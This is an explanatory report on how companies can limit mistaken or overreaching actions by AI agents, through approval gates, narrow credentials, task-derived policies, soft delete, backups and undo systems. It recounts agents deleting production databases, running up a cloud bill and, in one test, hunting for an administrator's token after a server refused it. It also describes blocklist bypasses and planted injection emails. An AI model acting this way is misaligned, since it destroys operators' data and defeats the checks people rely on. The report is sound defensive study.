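OpenAI's programming agent Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and what it can reach over the network. It needs approval only to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says users can have a separate agent review these requests in their place, without changing the sandbox's limits. The reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company turns on this review when it uses Codex internally, and also requires the sandbox and approval for unfamiliar internet addresses.

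Claude Code requires approval mainly based on the kind of action, while Codex requires it when an action crosses the sandbox boundary. A boundary gate produces fewer requests, which should reduce approval fatigue, but it gives less protection to valuable files inside the sandbox, which the agent can change without asking. Commands that use a cloud credential normally need network access, so a boundary gate can catch them unless someone has already approved the provider's address for routine work.

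Some developers require a person to approve certain actions, whatever the user prefers. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents prepare large scientific computations. An agent must ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for ordinary commands. It must also ask before writing outside the user's working folders, because doing so could alter the agent's own permissions.

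### Rules that users write in advance

People who tire of deciding case by case could set rules in advance instead. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no background in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. The third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

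The people who decided every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions, the group with the model blocked 53.9 per cent, and those who wrote rules blocked only about 40 per cent. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of the rule writers after the other two groups were complete, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

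In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users approved 46 per cent of them. Even if a model detects every unrequested action, referring them to a person prevents only those the person rejects.

However, some of these approvals may have been right. Nearly everyone agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but a user who understands the proposal and agrees to it has authorised the call. Yan's measure still counts the approval as a failure. It would be a real failure if the user had not understood the request, or had approved it only because nothing was at stake in a simulation.

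These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. These people read plain-language descriptions and made at most 18 decisions, while the testers read commands during long sessions. The actions were too different for a direct comparison, but we would expect such a gap if people judge requests better when they are clear and few.

### Approving a plan

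A person can also approve a plan before the agent starts. Some products, such as the programming agent Devin, ask users to approve the whole plan instead of each step. In Claude Code, users reject 39 per cent of plans, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They evidently read plans and are willing to object to them. A plan is written in ordinary language and needs approval only once, before the agent has done any work.

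Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, since a user may just prefer a different design. A plan also can't list every command in advance. An engineer who approves "find unused servers and remove them" has agreed to the aim without knowing which servers the agent will select. If the gate treats this approval as covering every deletion, it repeats the mistake of the classifier that treated "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite history.

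It is safer for the agent to get its plan approved first and then, for anything irreversible, to ask again once it has a list of targets. Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 per cent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end.

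*Hedwig* (2026) describes a research system that adapts the number of check-ins to each user. If a user approves nearly everything, the system infers that they want fewer interruptions and stops checking in about low-risk plans, though it still does so for security-sensitive files. This would reduce fatigue, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue rather than a stable preference. If so, the system could remove a check because the user had stopped paying attention to it. Limiting the change to low-risk plans makes this less serious, as long as the system judges the risk correctly.

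### Confirmation outside the agent's reach

Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval existed only as text in the conversation, so nothing enforced it. An approval gate in the agent framework is stronger, because the framework holds back the command regardless of what is in the model's context. But the gate may still depend on settings that the agent can edit, or cover only commands that pass through that framework.

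The system that carries out the action can impose its own gate. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents with a gate on the server that refused destructive requests regardless of the credential used. It refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one run, it refused an agent seven times, and the agent later reported trying several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup settings file. A gate that relied on the credential would probably have accepted that token. The experiment was small and its preset analysis produced no verdict, but this run shows why the refusal should not depend on which token the agent finds.

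A server that refuses every destructive request also blocks legitimate ones, so somebody must be able to confirm those. The confirmation should go through a channel that the agent can't use, as when a bank sends a code to a customer's phone before a large transfer. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at the robotics company Nuro built a prototype that automatically approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person through the messaging service Slack. He shelved it when auto mode appeared.

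A confirmation channel offers no protection if the agent can access it. An agent that manages its user's email could open a confirmation link sent there, and one with the user's Slack login could approve its own request. The person confirming also needs to see the server's record of the target. For the most damaging actions, a company can require a second person, as Amazon did for production access after the Cost Explorer outage. This also takes a colleague's time, so it is practical only when requests are rare enough for both people to read them.

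## Limiting what an agent's credentials allow

Limiting a credential's permissions can block a mistaken action even when nobody recognises the mistake. If a credential lacks permission to delete databases, the cloud provider refuses every deletion request made with it, however sensible the request looks. An approval gate works only if a person or a model recognises the mistake before it happens.

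In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*, still teach it from the original page. Saltzer and Schroeder said the rule's main benefit is that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it suits an agent that has misunderstood its task at least as well as one that an attacker controls.

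The limit also holds whatever the model believes. The provider will refuse the deletion even if the agent is certain that a production database is a test copy, or has lost an instruction because the framework shortened its conversation. In the earlier calculation about the cloud bill, narrower permissions reduce *L*, the loss when the agent is wrong, but don't change *p*, the chance that it is wrong.

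### A policy for the agent that cuts the bill

Suppose the furniture company keeps its production system in one cloud account and its test servers in another. Instead of an administrator's credential, the engineer gives the agent a credential with the following policy:

- The agent may read usage and billing records.
- It may stop a server that carries the label "agent may stop". It may not terminate one, which would remove the server for good.
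- It may not delete storage or databases.
- It has no access to the production account.
- The provider refuses anything else.

The last rule follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a system should list what it allows and refuse the rest. Users soon complain if somebody forgets to allow something they need, but nobody may notice a forgotten prohibition until it causes damage. The rule also prevents the agent from changing labels, because otherwise an agent that couldn't stop a server could add the label itself and try again.

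The table shows what happens when the agent makes three different mistakes.

| Mistaken action | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the returns servers in production for an abandoned test and tries to shut them down. | Blocked. The credential doesn't work in the production account. |
| It tries to delete an unused disk in the test account, which holds the only copy of an old product catalogue. | Blocked. The policy forbids deleting storage. |
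| It stops a labelled test server that a colleague had left idle between two experiments. | Allowed. The colleague has to restart the server and may lose an afternoon. |

The policy would have blocked the second action even if the disk had held nothing of value. A company also keeps paying for a stopped server's disks, so this agent saves less money than one with an administrator's credential. It can still give the engineer a list of disks that look unused, and the engineer can check and delete them.

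The policy fails when a label is wrong. Suppose an engineer builds the server that prints customers' return slips by copying an old test server, including its label, and leaves it in the test account. The agent sees a quiet server with the right label and stops it. The provider allows this because it can't check whether the label is correct, only that it is present. Customers can't print their slips until somebody restarts the server, and some cloud servers have temporary disks that lose their contents when the server stops. The company could make labels expire after a month unless somebody confirms them.

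The provider also checks each request separately. If the agent stops 40 labelled servers on the evening before a product launch, all 40 requests pass, although no engineer would have approved the whole batch. A limit on how many servers the agent may stop in an hour would prevent this.

Finally, the policy restricts only the credential, and the agent may have other ways to act. If it can edit the files that an automated system uses to build the company's servers, it can make that system delete a database with the system's own permissions. It may also find a more powerful credential, like the broad token at PocketOS. *Claude didn’t go rogue. Permissions did*, a blog post from the Identity Defined Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends searching for such credentials before the agent does.

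### Separate accounts

One such limit is to keep production in a separate account from everything else. When a request arrives, the provider looks up which account the credential belongs to. A test credential can't delete a production disk, even if the agent copies the disk's exact identifier into the command, because the credential has no access to the production account.

This doesn't depend on anyone labelling things correctly, and it would have stopped an agent that confused two similar names. InfoQ recommends going further by giving each agent's work its own account, so the company can impose strict rules there without hindering anyone else.

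Staff have to maintain several copies of the same set-up to keep the accounts separate. The separation also fails when people put things in the wrong account, as the engineer did with the server for return slips. Some tasks have to be done in production. An agent that has to repair the live database needs access to it, so separate accounts can't protect the database from that agent.

### Credentials that last for one task

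A company can also limit how long a credential works. When an engineer starts a task, the agent framework requests access from a token service. The service verifies the requester's identity, looks up the role for this kind of task and issues a token that expires after, say, an hour. It can also narrow the role's permissions for that task, for example to one group of servers. The provider checks the expiry time with every request and refuses the token after that.

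If an agent leaves a short-lived token in a log, another agent that finds it a week later can't use it. But a short lifetime doesn't prevent mistakes during the task. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a token that lasted only a minute would still have allowed it.

Long tasks can outlast an agent's credentials. If a token expires while an agent is moving a database, the move may stop with half the records in each place. The framework can renew the token automatically, but if it always does so, the credential is permanent in practice.

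Permissions can also outlast the part of a task that needed them. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that addresses this "lingering authority" by issuing a token for each subtask and revoking it as soon as the subtask ends. For example, an agent allowed to delete temporary files at the start of a job can't use that permission an hour later to delete old backups it comes across.

### Temporary elevation on request

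An agent can start with read-only permission and request more when it needs it. In each request, it specifies the operation, the resource and the time required, such as "delete disk 14 in the test account, within the next ten minutes". A person or a fixed rule then approves or rejects the request. If it is approved, the token service issues a second, short-lived token that allows only that deletion.

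The Identity Defined Security Alliance recommends this for any operation that deletes or changes production resources, along with a person's approval if the result can't be undone. Its blog post argues that no plausible job requires a coding agent to hold permanent rights to delete a storage volume. That seems right for most coding work, though an agent used to remove expired data would need such rights every day.

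Saltzer and Schroeder argued for dividing power in this way because no single accident can open a lock that needs two keys held by different people. This protection is weaker if the person with the second key approves everything, so privilege elevation has all the problems of approval.

### Hard denials

A hard denial is a rule that overrides any permission. In AWS, the people who run a company's accounts can attach such rules to a whole account from outside it. AWS checks for denials first and refuses any request that matches one, even a request made with the account administrator's credentials. If an engineer mistakenly gives an agent too broad a role, a denial on deleting databases still applies.

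Denials work much less well when they are matched against the text of commands. Many users give their agents a list of forbidden commands, and the agent framework compares each command with the list. Rashidi reports that ShellSieve, a system that searches for ways around such lists, tested 1,709 of them from public code repositories and found that between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. For instance, a list that forbids the usual command for deleting a file won't stop a short Python script that deletes the same file. An agent may write such a script because it prefers to, without trying to evade the list.

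A cloud provider's denial blocks the operation itself, however the agent phrases the command. The company still has to think of every operation it wants to forbid, including any the provider adds later, so it is safer to combine denials with a policy that allows only the operations it lists.

### Spending limits and the DN42 bill

An agent can do expensive damage without deleting anything. InfoQ reports a case from May 2026 in which somebody gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobby network whose members mostly run small, cheap servers. The agent decided it needed five servers with 48 processors each, plus load balancers and other services. It then submitted its set-up file repeatedly, which created duplicates of the whole arrangement.

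The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS then reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

The agent's misjudgement may not explain the whole bill. Lan Tian, the engineer who documented the case, also recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) how members of the network misled the agent and tried to run up its operator's data traffic charges. InfoQ's account leaves this out.

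A budget alert would have done little good. AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours late, so the alert can arrive after the agent has spent the money. The log that records server creation is only minutes behind. A company that sets alerts on that log could notice five huge servers within minutes, if someone is available to read the alert.

A limit on what the agent can create requires nobody to be watching. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant whom InfoQ quotes, suggests a hard denial on expensive types of server. The company should limit their number too, since this agent kept making copies. If *n* is the most servers the agent can run, *h* the highest price per hour and *t* the number of hours before anyone notices, the servers can cost at most

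*n* × *h* × *t*

For ten servers at five cents an hour and a full day's delay, the formula gives $12. It leaves out data traffic, which AWS charges for separately and which the members of DN42 deliberately tried to increase, so a company would need another limit for traffic.

### Tokens that record who acts for whom

When an agent uses its user's login, the provider can't apply different rules to the agent and the user. A delegation (or "on behalf of") token names both, which lets the provider treat them differently. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account held with another, already has a way to issue these tokens. The user logs in and agrees to the delegation, and the agent proves its identity separately. The authorisation server then issues the token, and the service that receives it can check both names.

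The company can then allow an action only if the user, the agent and the task all permit it:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

Suppose the engineer may stop and delete servers in every account, the agent may only stop them, and the task concerns the test account. The token then allows the agent only to stop servers in the test account. If the agent misbehaves, the company can cancel its access without locking out the engineer.

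The arrangement becomes harder to maintain when one agent passes work to another. Each new token should name every party in the chain, so that the last service can trace the request back to a person. Rashidi describes a proposal that includes a proof that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it. He also describes an extension of OAuth that turns permissions written in ordinary language into settings an administrator can audit.

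Delegation tokens settle who asked for what, which matters a great deal after an accident. They contain no record of what the user meant.

### Deriving the policy from the task

Writing a policy by hand for every task would take longer than doing many of the tasks, so several research systems have a language model write the policy.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, an early example from Google. A model reads the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools and some background that the developer trusts, such as folder names. It then writes a policy that sets out whether the agent may use each tool and with what inputs, and gives reasons that a person can read. A conventional program checks each of the agent's actions against the policy. When a user called Alice asked for replies to urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send messages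 only if they came from Alice's address, went to addresses at her company and had "urgent" in the subject line. It forbade deleting any email.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files, and repeated the tests five times. The agent could use one of three policies or none.

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 |
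| Fixed, allowing no changes at all | 0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

With Conseca, the agent completed two fewer tasks out of 20. Some of Conseca's refusals were overly literal. For example, it blocked the agent from creating an empty summary file because the task didn't strictly require one, and the simple agent in the test couldn't find another way to do the task. A more capable agent might work around such refusals and fail fewer tasks.

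The fixed policy that forbade only deletion reduced task completion almost as much as Conseca did, so the case for Conseca depends on what else it prevents. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email that asked the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, while the fixed policy never blocked it. The researchers tested only one such email and call their results preliminary.

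Conseca writes its policy before the agent starts, so the policy may not fit if the agent discovers halfway through what the task involves. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) allows the policy to change during the task. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to find out why the test account costs so much and stop the waste. The first policy might allow the agent only to read bills. The bills point to one group of servers, so the model that writes the policy proposes letting the agent stop servers in that group. The agent then learns that only two of them are idle, and the model proposes limiting the permission to those two.

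Progent treats the two proposals differently. If A(P) is the set of actions that the present policy allows and A(P′) the set under the proposed one, Progent accepts the change automatically when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must allow nothing that the old one forbade. A conventional program that checks logical formulas compares the two policies, so a misled model can't widen the policy unnoticed. Limiting the permission to two servers passes this check, but adding permission to stop servers in the group requires approval from the user or from a rule the user has set.

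On AgentDojo, a collection of everyday tasks with hostile instructions planted in the material, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. The first policy, without updates, cut it to 2.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the result doesn't depend on good approvals. Agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent, with at most a marginal loss for some models. Only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions. If that held in ordinary work, the system would rarely interrupt anyone, but it may not, because many of these tasks had clear goals from the start.

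These results provide little evidence about misunderstanding. A planted instruction comes from outside the user's request, so a policy based on the request excludes it. But an agent may misread the request itself, and the model that writes the policy can misread it in the same way. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and both models think this includes the shared server, the policy will allow the agent to delete branches there. In the main tests, GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can produce a policy that allows too much.

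Progent's standard refusal message could make a misunderstanding worse. It gives the agent a reason for the refusal and asks it to "try other tools or arguments" and finish the user's task. That is good advice for an agent distracted by a planted email, but an agent that wrongly believes its task requires a deletion might respond by trying to delete the same thing another way. A better message for that agent would explain that the limit is deliberate and tell it to ask the user.

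Later systems vary the source of the policy and the way they enforce it. Rashidi's survey covers several:

- AgentBound works out the permissions from the source code of the tools.
- FORGE has people write the rules in a formal logical language.
- Agent-Sentry learns what normal work looks like from past runs. It stopped 94.3 per cent of the planted instructions that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1 per cent of harmless runs through, so it blocked about one harmless run in 20.
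- The Open Agent Passport checks each action before it runs. With a strict policy, it cut attackers' success from 74.6 per cent to zero.

A result of zero harmful actions means little without the number of tasks the agent could still complete. The strictest policy in Tsai and Bagdasarian's test blocked every harmful action, but the agent completed no tasks.

Enforcement also depends on someone writing the policy correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. Rashidi found that every enforcement system in his survey assumes a competent policy author, and that none measures how often authors make mistakes.

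### Whether permissions can match intentions

Many engineers doubt that permissions can do much about misunderstanding, because permissions are less specific than intentions. For example, an engineer may want an agent to stop only the servers that nobody needs, but no cloud provider offers a permission for that. Rashidi similarly argues that research systems determine whether an agent may take a type of action, while an overeager agent often takes a permitted action when nobody wants it.

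Migdal (2026), in *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket*, puts the objection more strongly, arguing that access control establishes who is calling but not what the agent is about to do or why. He is right that access control does not check the reason for an action. But a cloud provider does check the operation and the resource, so a credential without permission to delete tables would have prevented the deletion in his example. The example was a staged demonstration in which a file contained instructions for the agent to delete the table. Migdal's article first appeared on a security company's site and recommends products that evaluate an agent's intent.

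The best reply to the objection is that a permission can be useful without matching exactly what the company intended. The policy for the cloud bill doesn't distinguish needed servers from unneeded ones, but it ensures that a wrong guess by the agent leads to a restart rather than a lost database. The company still has to deal with the smaller mistakes, but it can survive them.

It is also hard to know in advance which permissions an agent will need. An agent with too few will interrupt people and fail at tasks, and an engineer who tires of this may give it an administrator's credential after all. But granting too many permissions can cost far more than granting too few. In the earlier example, deleting a server without asking risked an average loss of $2,000, while a question cost $20. Withholding the permission to delete would therefore be worthwhile even if it led to almost 100 interruptions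 for each server the agent would otherwise have deleted without asking.

The same calculation supports giving agents broad read access, since reading a log can't break anything and an agent that knows more may misjudge less. But excessive reading was the most common overstep in Cao and colleagues' tests, so a company might let an agent read all its server logs while keeping it out of staff mailboxes.

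A refusal can also send an agent looking for other credentials, so narrow permissions are much safer when it has none within reach.

Nobody seems to have measured how often permissions would prevent this kind of failure. Rashidi suggests an easy test: take the recorded runs in which agents overstepped and replay them against a system such as PORTICO. The answer would probably depend on the kind of overstep. Permissions could easily stop an agent from searching the folder of login keys while tidying a project, because the task never requires that folder. It would be much harder to stop the agent from deleting the wrong file inside the project, because tidying up requires permission to delete files there.

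### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 *Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*. The term covers harmful actions that follow from a model's unexpected or ambiguous output, whatever caused it, so it includes honest mistakes as well as attacks. OWASP traces the risk to tools that do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without approval. It advises developers to remove unneeded tools and prefer narrow ones, so the furniture company's agent would get a tool that stops servers instead of one that runs any command. It also advises them to have the receiving system check every request instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed.

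OWASP's separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, has entries for misuse of legitimate tools and abuse of identity and privilege. It recommends permissions that are limited to one task and expire. It also extends least privilege to "least agency", which means giving an agent no more independence than the work requires. Under that rule, a company would first ask whether a job needs an agent. A fixed script that stops every labelled server at seven in the evening might save nearly as much money, and engineers could read the script before it runs.

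Both lists are advice, and NIST's recent work on agents is also voluntary, including the ten tenets of October 2026, which treat each agent as a separate identity. But NIST's older catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, requires least privilege for users and for processes acting on their behalf, and US federal agencies must apply that control to all but their least sensitive systems. An agent that works for a federal employee is such a process. The catalogue leaves each agency to decide which permissions a task needs, and NIST's concept paper still lists that as an open question for AI agents.

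## Making mistaken actions recoverable

Some mistakes get past approval gates and narrow permissions. An engineer may approve a deletion without reading the request, or a wrong label may let an agent stop a server that customers need. The damage then depends on whether somebody can undo the action.

### What can be undone

An engineer can restart a stopped server and find everything still on its disks. A database restored from an hourly backup lacks the orders customers placed after the backup. Nobody can undo an email that a customer has already read.

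Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. The examples here come from the furniture company.

| Class | What it takes to recover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a bill |
| Restorable | The principal can put back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Cancelling an order for a fixed fee |
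| Hard to recover | Another person's help or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Emailing the customer list to a supplier |

They count any loss of service as hard to recover, even if an engineer can restart the server within minutes. This is strict but defensible, since restarting the server doesn't make up for the afternoon when customers couldn't return anything.

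An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the principal can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. PocketOS did not meet the second condition. Its data still existed, but Crane had to wait for Railway to restore it.

An action's class depends on the system as well as the command. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost drafts from a rich text editor. When the page itself saved every keystroke, the draft survived in all three. They automated the browsers in different ways, which may explain some of the difference between browsers, but the results still show that "close tab" can't have a single class.

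They also drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and agreed with the draft on only 75 of 148 ratings. Sufi rated most of the others more serious than the draft had. Even people who know the scheme well may therefore disagree about what can be undone.

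Using these classes to decide when to ask for approval does not always reduce interruptions, although in principle a gate could ask only about actions that are hard to undo. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs, their gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than a gate that asked before every change. One reason is that their gate became stricter about sending anything out once the agent had read data it might leak.

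### Previews

A preview, such as Terraform's plan, lists an agent's changes before any of them takes effect. Abdelwahab describes a similar preview in Railway's dashboard. When a user removes a database, the removal appears in a list of pending changes, and the user can discard it before deploying the rest.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers build previews into their APIs, the interfaces that programs use. AWS already offers "dry runs" for some requests, which test whether a request would succeed without carrying it out. The proposed previews would also show the user the resulting state and let them approve it.

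A preview works best when the agent has chosen the wrong target and the person reading the preview can recognise the mistake. An engineer who sees "returns-production" in a list of servers to delete is likely to object, but might overlook a standby server with an unfamiliar name. A preview also doesn't help if nobody reads it, as happened with the plan at DataTalks.Club. An agent may also bypass the preview, as the one at PocketOS did when it sent its request directly to Railway's API.

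### Railway's 48-hour delay

Soft delete hides or freezes data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. Railway already had soft delete in April 2026, but whether it applied depended on how the request arrived.

Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the dashboard handled a deletion. Railway first checked that the user was an administrator and, if the account used two-factor login, asked for the second factor. It then scheduled the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emailed the administrators. If someone cancelled, Railway restored the volume. Otherwise, it destroyed the data when the 48 hours ended.

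A deletion through the API took effect immediately. In the code from Abdelwahab's earlier post, the deletion function also destroys a volume immediately by default. It uses the safer, delayed deletion only if the request asks for a delay and identifies both the user and the set of changes.

Another customer had the same problem eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, though their post doesn't mention an agent. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes having two volumes attached at the same place and deleting one through the API to resolve the conflict, but the deleted volume held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The API documentation did warn of this, as the employee pointed out, but the warning didn't help a customer who believed they were deleting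 the other volume.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave API deletions the same delay (*Changelog #0288*, 2026), an approach Abdelwahab sums up as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Deleting a volume through the API used to delete its backups as well, and he writes that Railway now delays their deletion too.

The delay would have helped PocketOS a great deal. The rental offices were missing their bookings by Saturday morning, well within 48 hours, and an administrator could have cancelled the deletion without waiting for Railway's engineers.

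However, soft delete doesn't prevent an outage. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer found a deleted volume still listed, reattached it and couldn't open any of its files. According to Railway's automated reply, a volume is frozen during the waiting period, and the way to recover it is through a link emailed to administrators. The customer didn't use the link and lost the data, which came from a development system.

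Soft delete also protects only against deletion. An agent that empties every table in a database, or overwrites records with wrong data, leaves the volume in place and never triggers the delay. In May 2026, after the change, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported replacing a production volume by accident. The reply was that a deleted volume could still be restored, but that if the customer had wiped it, there was "no path forward". pernorrgren, in *Volume data loss*, described finding a live database with all its main tables empty and no backups configured, though the cause is unknown.

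The agent must also be unable to end the waiting period early. Railway's published code accepts a signal that overrides the delay and deletes the volume at once. The override helps a person who wants the data gone, but an agent that mistakes the volume's contents for test data might use it for the same reason.

### Backups that the agent cannot reach

Backups can repair many of the mistakes that soft delete misses, including wiped volumes and emptied tables. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends three kinds. Scheduled backups restore a volume to the time each copy was made. Railway keeps daily copies for six days, weekly copies for a month and monthly copies for three months. Point-in-time recovery stores every change and can restore the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. The third kind is an export that the customer makes and stores elsewhere.

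Daily backups and point-in-time recovery differ in how much recent data they lose. If an agent empties the orders table at five in the afternoon and the last daily copy dates from midnight, the company loses 17 hours of orders. Point-in-time recovery could restore the table to its state a minute before the mistake, but only if somebody had already switched it on.

They also differ in what an agent can destroy. Wiping a volume still deletes all of its scheduled copies, so the guide recommends automated exports to separate storage. If that storage belongs to the same Railway account, a token with full powers over the account might be able to delete the exports too. It is safer to keep a copy with another provider, as the Australian fund had done when Google Cloud deleted its systems. The agent's computer shouldn't hold a credential for that copy, and the backup program should be able to add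 files there but not remove them.

An agent that tries to repair its own mistake can delete backups in the process. Restoring a scheduled backup on Railway deletes every backup made after it, so an agent that restored last month's backup by mistake would lose the newer ones. Point-in-time recovery avoids this because it creates a second database and leaves the original running.

A backup may also fail, as Mastiff's reportedly did. Railway's guide therefore recommends regularly restoring an export into a scratch database and recording how long the restore took and how old the export was. From these numbers, the furniture company could tell, for example, that a mistaken deletion would cause three hours of downtime and lose a day of orders.

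### Starting small and limiting the rate

Suppose the agent wants to delete 50 servers that show little activity. The company could have it stop one, wait a day and continue only if nobody complains. If that server handles returns, customers will complain within hours and the other 49 are safe. The company can choose a typical server to stop first, so that a mistake in the agent's reasoning is likely to show up there.

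A rate limit gives similar protection without anyone choosing a sample. If the agent may delete *r* servers an hour and somebody notices the mistake after *t* hours, the company loses about *r* × *t* servers. With a limit of two an hour and three hours to notice, it loses six instead of 50.

A related check counts the deletions across a whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleanup command that stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted many files. The paper's system collected the deletions without applying them, then cancelled them all because their number exceeded a threshold.

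Neither method helps when one object holds everything of value, as at PocketOS, where the agent needed only one request. Both also fail if the effects take too long to appear. An agent could stop a standby server, wait a day without hearing any complaint, and then delete every other standby over the following week. A limit low enough to prevent a disaster can also slow legitimate work, since an agent with 1,000 expired files to remove would need more than four days at ten an hour.

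### Undo systems for agents

Patil and colleagues made an early case for building undo into agent frameworks. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Their prototype, GoEX, therefore lets the user reverse an action after the agent has taken it. When an action can't be reversed, such as sending an email, GoEX restricts which credentials the agent can use.

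GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. In the first, a language model writes a reverse command along with the original one, and GoEX tests the pair on a small imitation of the database. In the second, GoEX makes the change inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can save or discard together, and keeps the transaction open until the user decides. Keeping the transaction open guarantees a clean reversal but can slow the database down. Using a reverse command lets other users keep working, but the model may write the wrong one, particularly if it misunderstood what the original command would change.

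Later systems try to reverse whole tasks. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its actions and uses a score of the problem's severity to decide whether to keep or undo each batch. Such automatic rollback suits mistakes that set off an alarm, such as a change that makes a website return errors. It would not undo the deletion of a standby server, which sets off no alarm.

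Other systems run the agent on a copy. The prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) copies the project folder first and restores it from the copy after a failure. It recovered from all 20 failures the researchers caused. Installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, about 39 per cent longer, mostly because the prototype had to copy 250 megabytes.

Cordon applies file changes to a shadow copy that the agent sees as the real one, and it queues outgoing messages and requests. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the queued messages and requests, or discards them all. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with Git on five scripted failures, in 15 trials total.

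| Method | Median time to roll back | Median differences left over | Trials in which work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git did badly because it restores only tracked files, and the failed tasks had left untracked files behind. Removing those fixed most cases, but it didn't fix one in which the agent had changed a file's permissions. Nobody would notice a difference of a few milliseconds, so Cordon's speed matters less than its completeness.

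Cordon also intercepted the harmful action in all 45 risky tasks the researchers built, whereas simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14. Most of these tasks involved leaked secrets or changes to sensitive files, which a general policy can forbid. A misread request is harder to catch this way. If an agent drafts a polite email to the wrong customer, the queue delays it, but no general rule identifies it as a mistake. The user would have to read the email before Cordon sent it.

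Restoring files can also leave them inconsistent with running programs, as *DeltaBox* (2026) points out. A program that has already loaded the agent's bad settings will keep using them after the settings file is restored. In the paper's comparison of existing tools, file-system snapshots don't save running programs, and snapshots of a Firecracker virtual machine save them but not the files.

A framework can always shorten an agent's context to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse changes to the outside world, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes. If it shortens the context after the agent has sent an email, the agent has no record of the email and may send it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together, and keeps notes on what went wrong so that the agent doesn't repeat the attempt. Wu and colleagues cut off the network in CAPER because a rollback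 can't recall anything that has left the isolated copy.

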